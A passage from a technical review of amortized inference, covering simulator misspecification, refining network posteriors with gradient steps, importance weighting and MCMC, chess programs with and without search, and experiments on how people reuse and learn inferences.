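All these calibration tests use simulated data, so a network can pass them and still fail on real data that the simulator would never produce. Such data can arise when the simulator is misspecified, meaning that it does not match the real process. The training loss does not constrain the network's output for these data because they never occur in the simulations.

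In the Gaussian example, an observation of 15 is more than ten standard deviations from the mean and would essentially never occur in training. One network might extend the rule x/2 and output a mean of 7.5, while another might level off at 4. If they agree on ordinary observations, their training losses are practically identical. Both might also output the usual variance of 0.5, although their training provides no basis for that value at 15.

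Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, divide the amortization gap for a real observation into error that depends on how the training simulations are distributed and extrapolation error, which arises when the observation lies outside the simulator's range. They measure the gap with the average of log q(θ|x), as in step 4 above, instead of the ELBO.

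They prove a bound for the part that depends on the training distribution. Let d be the distance between a simulated dataset and the real one, after reducing both to the same summary statistics, and let w be the weight that the simulation receives in training. Then

gap ≤ 4C₁ × E[w d] + 2C₂ × √E[w d²] + 2C₃ × E[w d^κ]

where E averages over the simulations. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on how sharply the network's output and the true posterior change with the data, and κ, which is greater than 1, describes the posterior's smoothness. Giving more weight to simulations near the real data reduces all three terms. If training uses only simulations within a small distance ε, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

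The constants are generally unknown, so the bound can guide the choice of simulations but doesn't give a usable error estimate for a particular dataset. It also describes the best network for the weighted training distribution, so it leaves out the error from having only a few simulations nearby. This error is a reason not to make ε too small. The bound is uninformative for data outside the simulator's range.

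Kelly and colleagues combine two remedies, preconditioning and an error model. Preconditioning gives more weight in training to simulations that resemble the real data. The weights depend only on each simulation's data, not on its parameters, so the correct posterior for each dataset stays the same. The error model treats each observed summary statistic as a value the simulator could have produced plus an error that is usually small but occasionally large. The method samples plausible error-free values, gives them to the network, and averages the resulting posteriors.

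They tested this on a model that can generate only positive numbers, with one unknown parameter whose target value was about 0.79. The observed data contained 5% contamination centred on −1, so the smallest observation was usually one that the model could not produce. Each method had 20,000 simulations per dataset, and the results cover 100 datasets:

| Method | Root-mean-square error | 95% intervals that contain the target |
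|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.01 | 0% |
| Error model only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Preconditioning only | 0.40–0.46 | 17–19% |
| Both | 0.07–0.09 | 85–98% |

The ranges cover two ways of choosing the nearby simulations. Neither remedy worked alone, because this problem combined impossible data with a prior that generated extreme simulations. The target was the parameter that best matched the mean and variance of the contaminated data, ignoring the minimum. The result therefore counts as a success only if one agrees that the minimum was the statistic to disregard.

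In another test, on a time series with a small drift that the model left out, the standard network's 95% intervals for the noise level contained the true value every time. But its average error was 0.40 and its root-mean-square error 0.49. The true value was 0.1 and the prior was uniform between 0 and 1, so returning the prior would have given the same figures. The network had apparently learned almost nothing about the noise level, which could not be seen from the coverage alone.

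The error model also helps detect misspecification. For each summary statistic, it gives a probability that the error is of the large kind, which can show the researcher where the simulator needs work. A more general method is the posterior predictive check, in which the researcher draws parameters from the network's posterior, runs the simulator with them, and compares the results with the real data. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that this check can make the fit look better than it is, because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. If the check fails, either the simulator or the network could be at fault.

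Researchers can include a mismatch in the simulator if they can anticipate it. Huang, Lee and He simulated pairs of clinical studies that differed in their patients, their outcomes or both. In the harder cases with shifted outcomes, their network's bias was up to five times lower than that of the best conventional method. Simulating mismatches brings more real datasets within the training range, but the network must also handle more kinds of problem.

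### The cost of covering many models

Psychologists who study quick decisions face this trade-off whenever they change an experiment or a model, because an ordinary posterior network then needs retraining. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for many variants of three families of decision models, which cover choices between two options, choices among several, and responses on a continuous scale. The network takes a description of the model variant as input along with the data.

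They compared it with dedicated networks for five variants of each family. The five dedicated networks together used 32 million simulations, as many as each broader network. Parameter error is on a normalized scale, and posterior contraction measures how much the posterior narrows relative to the prior:

| Model family | Parameter error: dedicated | One family | All three | Contraction: dedicated | One family | All three |
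|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.091 | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Several options | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.803 | 0.786 | 0.750 |
| Continuous | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.859 |

The paper summarizes the broader networks' parameter error as within about 15% of the dedicated networks' and their contraction as 2–4 percentage points lower. The network for all three families falls slightly outside these ranges in some cases, with errors up to 17% higher and contraction up to 5 points lower. Calibration remained good, so the broader networks mostly lost precision rather than becoming overconfident.

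The networks gave very similar distributions for each parameter on its own, but their joint distributions differed. The researchers trained a classifier to tell samples from two networks apart, a task on which chance accuracy is 50%. It scored 67–70% when comparing the single-family networks with the dedicated ones. Training the broader network on more simulations reduced the difference. A psychologist interested in one parameter might not notice it, but it could matter for a question about how two parameters vary together. The dedicated networks are themselves approximations, so this comparison doesn't show how far either posterior is from the exact one.

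A successor, described in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 14.6 billion model variants after about a day of training on one GPU. Its 192 million simulated training datasets could include at most 1.3% of those variants. Its parameter errors were still only 9–17% higher than those of dedicated networks, which shows that a network can generalize well across combinations of familiar components.

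The network had more difficulty with a new family of decision models. Without further training, it recovered some of the parameters, but its posteriors were miscalibrated. Training on another 12.8 million simulations from the new family largely corrected the calibration, though the typical parameter error was still 0.134, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks.

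## Correcting the fast answer with computation on the single case

More training can improve a network's answers to a whole class of questions. When only a few answers are bad, it may take less computation to keep the network and correct those answers individually. This method, called refinement, starts from the network's output and improves it with computation on the single case. The extra computation uses the observation again, so it can include details that the network missed.

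### A few steps from the network's answer

The network that registers only the sign of x outputs a mean of 0.564 for every positive x, while the correct posterior mean is x/2. For a single observation, the ELBO changes with the mean m at the rate

gradient = (x − m) − m

The first term measures the mismatch with the observation, and the second measures the mismatch with the prior mean, which is zero. Computing them requires the generative model but not the posterior. Each refinement step adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size, to m. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the distance between m and x/2, which divides the gap by four. At x = 4, two steps move the mean from 0.564 to 1.28 and then to 1.64, and the gap falls from 2.06 nats to 0.52 and then to 0.13. At x = 1, refinement can gain only 0.004 nats.

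A step size of 0.5 would give the exact answer in one update, while a step size of 1 would make m jump between 0.564 and 3.436 forever. In a model with many hidden variables, the best step size is unknown and may differ between variables and between observations.

### Building refinement into training

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, made refinement part of training. For each observation, their method works as follows:

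1. The encoder outputs starting parameters λ₀ for q.
2. K gradient steps raise the ELBO for this observation and end at λ_K.
3. The decoder's weights change to raise the ELBO at λ_K.
4. The encoder's weights change to raise that same final ELBO, so the encoder learns to supply starting points from which K steps lead to a good result.

Earlier hybrids trained the encoder on its first guess or trained it to imitate the refined answer. Step 4 instead traces the effect of λ₀ through every refinement step. In the sign-only example, each step halves the starting mean's influence on the final mean, so more effective refinement weakens the encoder's training signal. Kim and colleagues did see models that relied too much on refinement and had poor starting points, which they prevented by capping large gradients.

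The first test of the method used short artificial sequences from a known generative model. The ELBO fell short of the estimated log-likelihood by 2.14 nats with an encoder alone, by 2.70 with 20 steps from a random start, and by 0.50 with 20 steps from the encoder's output.

The next test used questions and answers from Yahoo. The score was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. An ordinary variational autoencoder ignored its hidden variable and scored 62.5, slightly worse than a plain language model at 61.6. The semi-amortized version used its hidden variable and scored 60.4. Replacing the ordinary model's encoder at test time with a 40-step search from a random start improved its score by only 0.4. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the decoder learned from training on better posteriors. Using more refinement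 steps in testing than in training did not help.

The drawback is that training takes more computation, because it has to backpropagate through every refinement step. Kim and colleagues found that refinement matters most early in training, so using fewer steps later could save computation.

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, replaced the fixed step size with a learned network that takes the current λ and the gradient and outputs the next λ. In another version, the network receives the two mismatches separately, which worked better when only a few steps were allowed. An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case of one step from a fixed starting point. On handwritten digits, the learned updates converged faster than standard optimizers and reached better estimates. They also remained stable for hundreds of steps, although the network was trained with only 16.

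With the same decoder architecture, the learned updates reduced −log p(x) on digits from 84.14 to 83.84 nats and perplexity on news text from 323 to 285. Marino and colleagues trained the decoder along with the updates, so the improvements come from both better inference and a better generative model.

Both methods discard the intermediate estimates, but Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) reuse them in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*. At each step, their method draws a sample z from the current q and computes its importance weight, p(x, z) / q(z). It then trains the decoder on the logarithm of the average weight over all steps.

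Averaging the weights of several samples before taking the logarithm gives a tighter lower bound on log p(x). In the paper and lamp example, suppose q gives 50% to each of the two possible pairs. The weights are 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 and 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. The expected logarithm is −1.427 with one sample and −1.387 with the mean of two, which is closer to the true value of −1.347. Shu and colleagues prove that the average still gives a valid lower bound when the samples depend on one another because they come from successive refinement steps.

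They compared four ways of training the same architecture. The table gives the average log-likelihood of test images in nats, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Encoder only | Averaged weights, no refinement | Refinement | Refinement with reused weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | −89.83 | −89.02 | −89.65 | −88.80 |
| Street numbers | −2202.9 | −2148.7 | −2074.4 | −2059.6 |
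| Clothing | −1733.9 | −1705.3 | −1710.2 | −1699.4 |

Refinement alone gained 128 nats on the street numbers but only 0.18 on the characters, where it had almost no effect after the first 5,000 training steps. Reusing the weights helped on all three datasets, but the further gain of 15 nats on the street numbers is not much larger than the standard deviation of about 10 between runs with ordinary refinement.

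The reused weights also changed the posteriors. On the characters, the best Gaussian found by a 500-step search gave a bound 1.4 nats below the log-likelihood, compared with 0.1 after ordinary refinement. Weighted samples need not follow a Gaussian distribution, so training put less pressure on the decoder to keep its posteriors Gaussian.

### Correcting posterior samples

When a scientific simulator is fixed, refinement can wait until after training. The simplest form draws samples from the network's approximate posterior q and gives each its importance weight. The weights are all equal if q matches the true posterior, but otherwise a few samples may have most of the total weight.

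In the sign-only example, 1,000 weighted samples are as informative as about 992 samples from the true posterior at x = 1, but only 16 at x = 4. Taking one gradient step first raises the 16 to about 360. A wider q also helps. The network trained on simulated pairs has a variance of 0.682 instead of 0.5, and its 1,000 weighted samples at x = 4 are equivalent to 89 without any gradient step. Li and colleagues also consider too wide a distribution the better error, because weighting can usually correct it unless there are many parameters.

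Their workflow applies slower methods only to datasets that fail a check:

1. The network produces 2,000 posterior samples. The workflow accepts them if the dataset's summary statistics lie no further from the average simulation than 95% of the training simulations do.
2. For the remaining datasets, it computes importance weights and measures how heavy the tail of the largest weights is. Above a threshold of 0.7, reliable estimates would need an impractical number of samples. Below it, the workflow accepts the weighted samples.
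3. For datasets that fail again, it starts 2,048 short MCMC chains from the network's samples and checks whether they converge.

The four test problems were a model of extreme values, a model of yes-or-no outcomes, mouse perception experiments and human decision times:

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total minutes | MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 15 | 85 |
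| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Decision times | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 659 | 11,594 |

The totals include training. For the decision-time data, 80% of the total was spent on the 4.5% of datasets that reached MCMC, so the saving depends heavily on how few datasets need this slowest method. A small number of datasets, including 121 of the decision-time datasets, failed all three checks and needed longer runs or a revised model.

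By design, the first check flags about 5% of datasets even when nothing is wrong. This happened with the yes-or-no outcomes, where the rejected samples were of good quality. More seriously, the check accepts some poor posteriors, because the network can do badly even on a dataset that resembles the training simulations. Li and colleagues recommend computing importance weights for every dataset when accuracy is critical.

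Even rejected samples can be useful starting points for MCMC. They shortened the warm-up on two of the four problems and made little difference on the yes-or-no outcomes. On the mouse data, random starts were faster at first. *Compositional neural networks for multimodal X-ray and neutron scattering inversion* (2026) also combines a network with MCMC to infer the structure of materials. Its chains start from many of the network's samples instead of small variations on a single best fit, which helps when the posterior has several peaks.

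### When refinement is worth its cost

A system should refine when the expected gain in decision value exceeds the cost of the computation:

refine if E[value of decision after − value of decision before] > cost

We judge both values here by the correct posterior. In lossless compression, the comparison is direct because every nat of error lengthens the file. Suppose a step is worth taking only if it saves more than 0.2 nats. At x = 4, the first two steps qualify, saving 1.55 and 0.39 nats, but the third would save only 0.10. At x = 1, even the first step would save less than 0.2 nats.

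For other decisions, such as the earlier bet on the colour of the paper, the gap in nats can be a poor guide to the value of refinement. Suppose x = 4 and someone offers a bet that wins 1 if z is above 1 and loses 1 otherwise. The network gives this a 27% probability, so a person who trusts it declines. The correct probability is 92%, which makes the bet worth 0.84 on average. One refinement step raises the estimate to 66%, enough to accept. The second step removes another 0.39 nats but doesn't change the decision. If the bet is that z is above 0, the network's estimate is already 79%, so the person accepts without refinement, which would gain nothing despite the gap of 2.06 nats.

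Refinement gains more per step when it is applied to the right cases. For the sign-only network, one step removes about 0.14 nats on average over all observations, but about 1.1 nats on observations more than 3 from zero. To choose these cases, the system has to estimate the gain before refining, since it cannot know the exact gain without the refined answer. Several signals that take less computation can stand in for the exact gain.

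Measuring the distance from the training data takes almost no computation, but Li and colleagues found that it misses some bad answers. The gradient is more informative. In the sign-only example, the gap equals the gradient squared divided by four, and Marino and colleagues found on news text that gradients shrank as their estimates improved. But computing the gradient takes most of the computation in a refinement step, so it is better for deciding whether to continue refining than whether to begin. Importance weights need the model's probability for each sample. In Li and colleagues' tests, the importance-weighting stage took between 0.06 and 3 seconds per accepted dataset, compared with 4 to 57 seconds for MCMC.

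Gradients and importance weights can both fail to reveal a large amortization gap. Suppose the ball behind the box is at the left end with 90% probability, but the network outputs a narrow Gaussian around the right end. The amortization gap is 2.2 nats, but the gradient is almost zero because a small shift in either direction makes the fit worse, and the weights are almost equal because nearly all the samples come from the right end.

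A second network might output the left end, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, and the five networks in Kwon and colleagues' driving simulator did not.

### Chess with and without search

Game-playing programs divide the work in a similar way. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value network predicts the result of the game. These networks are amortized, while tree search does new computation for each position. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) treats decisions in general the same way, with learned habits of action as amortized inference and planning with a model as iterative inference. A chess program chooses a move rather than estimating a posterior, so its error is measured by playing strength instead of nats.

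AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position to a new position, which the value network evaluates. That evaluation updates the estimates for the moves that led there. Moves with a high policy probability or good results receive more visits, and the program plays the most visited move. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict the visit counts, so a single pass through the network can reproduce part of the search's result. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the cycle can repeat.

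In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. They used Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, to evaluate 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In fast games on Lichess, it was rated 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

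In a tournament between programs, Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much search adds to networks trained by self-play:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised the Elo rating of Leela's value network by 440 points. With a gap that large, the stronger player is expected to score about 93% against the weaker. The transformer was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the settings used to generate the training data, was rated 2711.

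The transformer's failures have different causes. It couldn't predict draws by threefold repetition because its input described the current position without the earlier ones. This resembles a conditioning gap, and a larger network with the same input would have the same problem. The transformer also had trouble finishing won games. Its training data scored every forced win at 100%, so it didn't learn to favor quick wins and could switch between plans until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues added special rules for both problems, and for the second they had Stockfish choose the move. A chess master also found occasional tactical mistakes, which are closer to ordinary amortization error.

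Part of the shortfall came from the architecture. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer around the geometry of the board and trained it on games that Leela had played with search. Without search, it reached 2466 on the same scale with about a third of the computation per move. The full Leela engine was rated more than 100 points higher with this network than with an older one, so better amortization also improved the search. The strongest engines still search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

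Leela's policy network also makes systematic errors that search can correct. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 chess puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the final output favored a quiet move in 68%. Safe play is usually right in ordinary games, so the errors fall on rare positions, like those of the sign-only network at large x. The search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move in these puzzles.

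This correction needed more search when the starting answer was bad. The full engine solved the puzzles with enough search, but it needed more when it started from the final layer's policy than from the previous layer's. The final layer did help on puzzles that the network already solved.

In 97% of the failures, Leela's value network rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen one, which could serve as a warning signal. Checking for it takes one evaluation per legal move, far fewer than a full search. Its usefulness also depends on how often the value network rates another move higher when the policy is right.

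### What the correction is measured against

All these methods need something to check an answer against. Variational autoencoders use the decoder, the workflow of Li and colleagues uses a formula for the probability of the data, and chess programs use the rules. A simulator that can only produce samples, like the one for the epidemic snapshot, doesn't supply the probabilities that importance weighting and MCMC require. It can still help by producing more simulations close to the real data, as in the work of Kelly and colleagues. A language model that reasons in writing also uses computation on a single question, but it often has no explicit model to check the result against.

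Refinement moves the answer towards the posterior of whatever model it uses, even when that model is wrong. Suppose the noise in x really has variance 4, but the model's noise variance is still 1. At x = 4, the correct posterior mean is 0.8. The sign-only network's estimate of 0.564 is close to this, but refinement moves it to 2. The ELBO, computed under the wrong model, rises by 2.06 nats, while the divergence from the correct posterior grows from 0.08 to 0.95 nats. At x = 0.5, refinement instead brings the estimate closer to the correct mean of 0.1, moving it from 0.564 to 0.25. The ELBO rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether refinement helped.

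In chess, this problem doesn't affect the moves themselves because the rules are exact, although errors in the value network still affect the search. An agent that plans inside a learned world model has no guarantee that the model predicts the effects of its actions correctly. If an obstacle is missing from the model's state, as in the driving simulator, searching through more imagined futures will not restore it, but a new camera image could.

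## Evidence that people reuse and learn inferences

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) suggested that people save effort by reusing earlier inferences, much as a chess program trained on the results of search can later find good moves with less search. Many theories of human reasoning assume that a general-purpose algorithm works out each case separately, so answering the same question twice would take twice the effort. Gershman and Goodman doubted this, citing examples such as a well-known picture of a dalmatian. Most people struggle to find the dog at first, but once they have found it, they recognize it instantly whenever they see the picture again.

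People seldom face the same question twice, but they often face related ones. For instance, each glance around a scene requires a slightly different inference. Gershman and Goodman therefore proposed that people store the answers to parts of a problem and combine them with new computation when another problem shares those parts. This requires only a memory for earlier answers, not a network trained to handle any observation.

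### Answers that depend on earlier answers

In an experiment testing this idea, 146 people learned about an army whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 50%. Every other officer defects with probability 70% if their superior has defected, and 30% if their superior is loyal. Participants were told what some officers had done, guessed whether another had defected, and rated their confidence.

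A simple question was how likely a middle-ranking officer was to have defected, given whether each of that officer's two subordinates had. A complex question was how likely the general was to have defected, given the same information and whether the general's other direct subordinate had defected. Answering the simple question is a step towards answering the complex one. If all three observed officers have defected, the probability that the middle-ranking officer has defected is 84%, which leads to a probability of 80% for the general. Someone who wrongly estimated 70% for the middle-ranking officer and reused that figure would get 76% for the general.

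Half the participants answered the simple question before the complex one, and the other half answered it afterwards. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the simple question into this calculation to predict their answer to the complex one. Predicted and actual answers correlated at 0.28 when the simple question came first, and at −0.11 when it came afterwards. As a control, they repeated the analysis for a question with the same structure as the complex one but no matching simple question, and found no significant correlation in either order.

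A correlation of 0.28 is modest. It accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, and with 73 people per group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.48. The contrast between the two orders is better evidence, since a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Reuse would be hard to detect in this task even if everyone did it. In the example above, an error of 14 percentage points in the simple answer changes the complex one by only 4 points, which random variation in the confidence ratings could easily hide.

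In a second experiment, 134 people answered the same questions as quickly as they could. Gershman and Goodman analysed response times for the 103 who gave the more probable answer to the complex question. Their speed advantage on the complex question over the control question was larger when the simple question had come first (p < 0.05), as expected if people retrieved its answer instead of working it out again. However, the paper labels its questions inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the complex question had the same position in both orders. If it came later in the order that allowed reuse, practice alone could explain some of the speed-up.

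Participants in both experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned 50 cents each. Careless answers would add noise but would not obviously make one order look better than the other. Several of the main results only just reach statistical significance, which is a bigger concern.

### Stored summaries or stored samples

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) investigated what people store. Participants imagined a friend looking at a photograph and naming one object in it, such as a table. They then estimated the probability that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Some participants saw the question without examples. For others, it listed typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object beginning with C") or atypical ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe).

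All three versions have the same correct answer, but typical examples raised people's estimates and atypical ones lowered them. Dasgupta and colleagues explain this with a mental version of MCMC, in which people think of one possible object after another, starting from the examples. Someone who starts with a chair quickly thinks of other likely objects, some beginning with C, while someone who starts with a cow soon moves on to objects that don't begin with C. The effect of the starting point fades as people think of more objects.

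Everyone then answered the same second question, which was about objects beginning with C or R and included no examples. Among the 84 people in the first experiment, those who had seen untypical examples in the first question also gave lower estimates for the second. Typical examples had no significant effect on estimates for the second question.

People could have carried over either a summary or the samples themselves. Suppose the correct probabilities are 30% for C and 10% for R, and that mentioning cows and canoes lowers the estimate for C to 20%. Someone who stores only that 20% adds 10% for R and answers 30% instead of 40%. More thought about the first question would have brought the stored figure closer to 30% and reduced the error. Someone who stores the imagined objects pools them with new ones when answering the second question. In the team's simulations of this case, more thought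 about the first question increases its influence on the second answer by adding old objects to the pool, while more thought about the second question dilutes that influence.

In the second experiment, 80 people had to remember a string of digits during one of the two questions, which should leave them less capacity for imagining objects. The carry-over should be stronger with digits during the first question if people store summaries, and with digits during the second if they store samples. The effect size was 0.80 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, which favours summaries, but these values are not far apart and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. Typical examples had a clear carry-over effect only in the second experiment.

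Half of the second questions were unrelated to the first, such as one about T or R after one about C, and for these the carry-over was weaker and not statistically significant. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.41 when they were related and 0.15 when they were not. People who had to remember digits during the second question also recalled them better when it was related to the first, which suggests that reuse left them with spare capacity. A longer report by the same team, *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, describes three experiments in which the first question again influenced the second only when the two were related.

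### Learning to infer

Stored answers help only when a new question contains an old one. In 2020, Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman proposed a more general theory, in which people learn a mapping from problems to answers, much as an inference network does. The mapping has limited capacity, so it is most accurate for the kinds of problem a person meets often. The theory aims to explain two well-known errors that look like opposites:

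- Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common something was before the new evidence.
- Conservatism is giving too little weight to the new evidence.

Suppose 10% of patients have an illness and a test is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. After a positive test, the probability of illness is 50%. Someone who ignores the base rate answers 90%, while someone who ignores the test answers 10%.

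Either habit could develop from practice in which it does little harm. If every illness a doctor sees has a base rate between 45% and 55%, and the test is 90% accurate, always answering 90% after a positive result is wrong by at most 2 percentage points. If the base rate is 10% and the tests are only 55% accurate, always answering 10% is also wrong by about 2 points. A learner who can track only one number would do well to ignore the base rate in the first setting and the test in the second. But on the problem above, both habits give answers that are wrong by 40 points.

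The 2020 study trained small neural networks on a distribution of probability problems. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with a single hidden unit reproduced conservatism, base-rate neglect and other human biases. The explanation depends on the network's limited capacity, because a network with enough capacity, trained well on the same problems, would come close to Bayes' rule and show neither conservatism nor base-rate neglect.

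People in the study also practised on different mixes of problems, in an experiment summarized in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022). One group repeatedly saw problems in which the evidence was informative and the base rates were not. They learned to effectively ignore base rates, then made errors on test problems where base rates mattered. Another group practised on problems with informative base rates and weak evidence, and made errors when the evidence was strong. Both groups were given the same test problems, so the difference in their answers must have come from the practice.

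This is the most direct evidence for learned inference in people, but it doesn't establish how they do it. Someone who notices that the base rates hardly matter and deliberately stops reading them would produce the same pattern without changing how they combine the two numbers. Warning participants before the test that base rates now matter could distinguish these explanations. A deliberate strategy should change at once, whereas a learned mapping should need further practice.

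Experience outside the laboratory may have similar effects. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* describes a 2017 study in which people reasoned about medical tests and came closer to Bayes' rule when the stated probabilities were believable. Nobody would use a test that gives a false alarm for 80% of healthy people, so that figure is not believable. Bayes' rule works equally well for any probabilities, so a general-purpose algorithm should not have this weakness. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, describe a network with two hidden units that showed the same pattern. It did much better when the correct answers came from the distribution it had trained on than from another. Unbelievable probabilities might also make people distrust the numbers, so the 2017 study is weaker evidence than the practice experiment.

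Other skills also shift from computation to memory with practice. Young children add two numbers by counting, so their response time grows with the smaller number. By age ten, they retrieve some sums from memory, and response time depends much less on the size of the numbers. People also take longer to recognize an object the further it is turned from its usual position, but this delay shrinks with practice. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews this kind of reuse as a general way for people to save computation.

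The brain might also do some of this work during rest, much as the sleep phase of the wake-sleep algorithm trains recognition connections without new data. In *Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map*, researchers prompted people to reactivate some memories during awake rest. The participants then had to infer which outcome went with each of several sounds. They were more accurate for sounds whose memories had been reactivated, but no faster. If rest had simply stored finished answers, we would expect faster responses too. Stronger memories of the individual links could explain the better accuracy without any stored inference.

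### Rival explanations

Human judgment could go wrong in these tasks for other reasons. In their simplest forms, the main explanations make different predictions about what should affect a person's next answer:

| Explanation | A related earlier question | An unrelated earlier question | Practice on a different mix of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Shifts the answer | No effect | No effect unless a stored answer applies |
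| Learned inference | Small shift | Smaller shift | Changes which information people neglect |
| A few mental samples, no memory | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Anchoring on the previous answer | Shifts the answer | Shifts it equally | No effect |
| A cost on precise beliefs | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The most obvious alternative explanation for the carry-over experiments is anchoring, in which people start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. But anchoring should link the answers to any two consecutive questions. In the army experiment, the group that could reuse its answer to the simple question saw the control question immediately afterward, yet the answers to those two questions were not significantly correlated. The photograph experiments also found a much weaker link between answers to unrelated questions. Anchoring could still explain these results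 if people anchor only on relevant answers, but that would be hard to distinguish from reuse. People might also reason explicitly that "C or R" must be at least as likely as "C" alone. That would count as reuse, but because the reasoning is deliberate, it would not be evidence of an automatic memory for inferences.

Answers in opinion surveys often depend on which question came first, but these order effects are harder to interpret. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* suggests that they may be related to the reuse of inferences. It also cites a rival account that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory, where the order of two measurements can affect their results.

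If people sample only a few possibilities, their estimates will be noisy and depend on where they start. This explains why listing cows and canoes lowers the answer to the first question. Sampling alone cannot explain an effect on the second question, because that question was the same for everyone, so Dasgupta and colleagues combine sampling with reuse.

Noisy sampling is a stronger rival as an explanation of base-rate neglect. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed people eight beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box. The box contained mostly blue or mostly green beads, and participants estimated which it was before the first draw and after each one. The researchers described the answers with a weighted version of Bayes' rule:

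log odds after the bead = ω₁ × log odds before it + ω₂ × log likelihood ratio of the bead

Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1. When ω₁, the weight on the prior, is below 1, the result is base-rate neglect. Because this weight applies again at every draw, older beads count for less and less. With ω₁ = 0.88, the value used in the simulations, the first of eight beads ends up with 41% of the weight of the last. In two online studies, the first with 151 participants, recent beads influenced people more than older ones, and beads that contradicted what people already believed also had more influence.

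Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people have only a noisy internal record of their earlier belief and sensibly give it less weight. If so, people with a noisier record should neglect base rates more and give more variable answers, and the data showed this relationship. This explanation does not require practice on a particular mix of problems. Base-rate neglect and conservatism can also occur together under the formula, since a person can have both ω₁ and ω₂ below 1. Finding both errors is therefore not enough to support learned inference. The distinctive prediction of learned inference is that the weights should change when the mix of practice problems changes.

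Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, start from the idea that the brain needs more resources to represent a more precise belief. A person therefore settles for a belief that is close to the Bayesian posterior but less precise. If λ is the strength of this cost, the best compromise is

chosen belief ∝ (Bayesian posterior)^(1/(1+λ))

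This flattens the posterior, so when someone estimates how often a coin lands heads, each new flip further weakens the influence of earlier ones. With λ = 1, even an endless run of heads raises the estimate only to about two-thirds. On average, people with this cost would overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If the brain instead penalized beliefs that made the world look unpredictable, people would make the opposite error. Measuring whether someone overestimates or underestimates small probabilities could help distinguish the two costs.

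The medical test shows how a precision cost differs from learned inference. When the correct answer is 50%, the formula for two possibilities leaves it unchanged. If the person learns the base rate first and flattens it before seeing the test result, the answer becomes 59% with λ = 0.25. Someone who has learned from practice to ignore base rates would answer 90%. The precision cost therefore predicts that answers depend on the order of the facts within a problem, but not on the mix of earlier problems. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues offer their theory as a possible additional ingredient and do not claim that it fits human data better than rival theories.

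These accounts are compatible, because memory could be noisy and precise beliefs could take more mental effort while people still learn shortcuts that suit the problems they usually face. The practice experiment supports learned inference rather than a fixed weighting of evidence, and the contrast between related and unrelated questions supports reuse rather than simple anchoring. Neither result shows how much of everyday human error comes from amortization.

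### Fast recognition and slower correction

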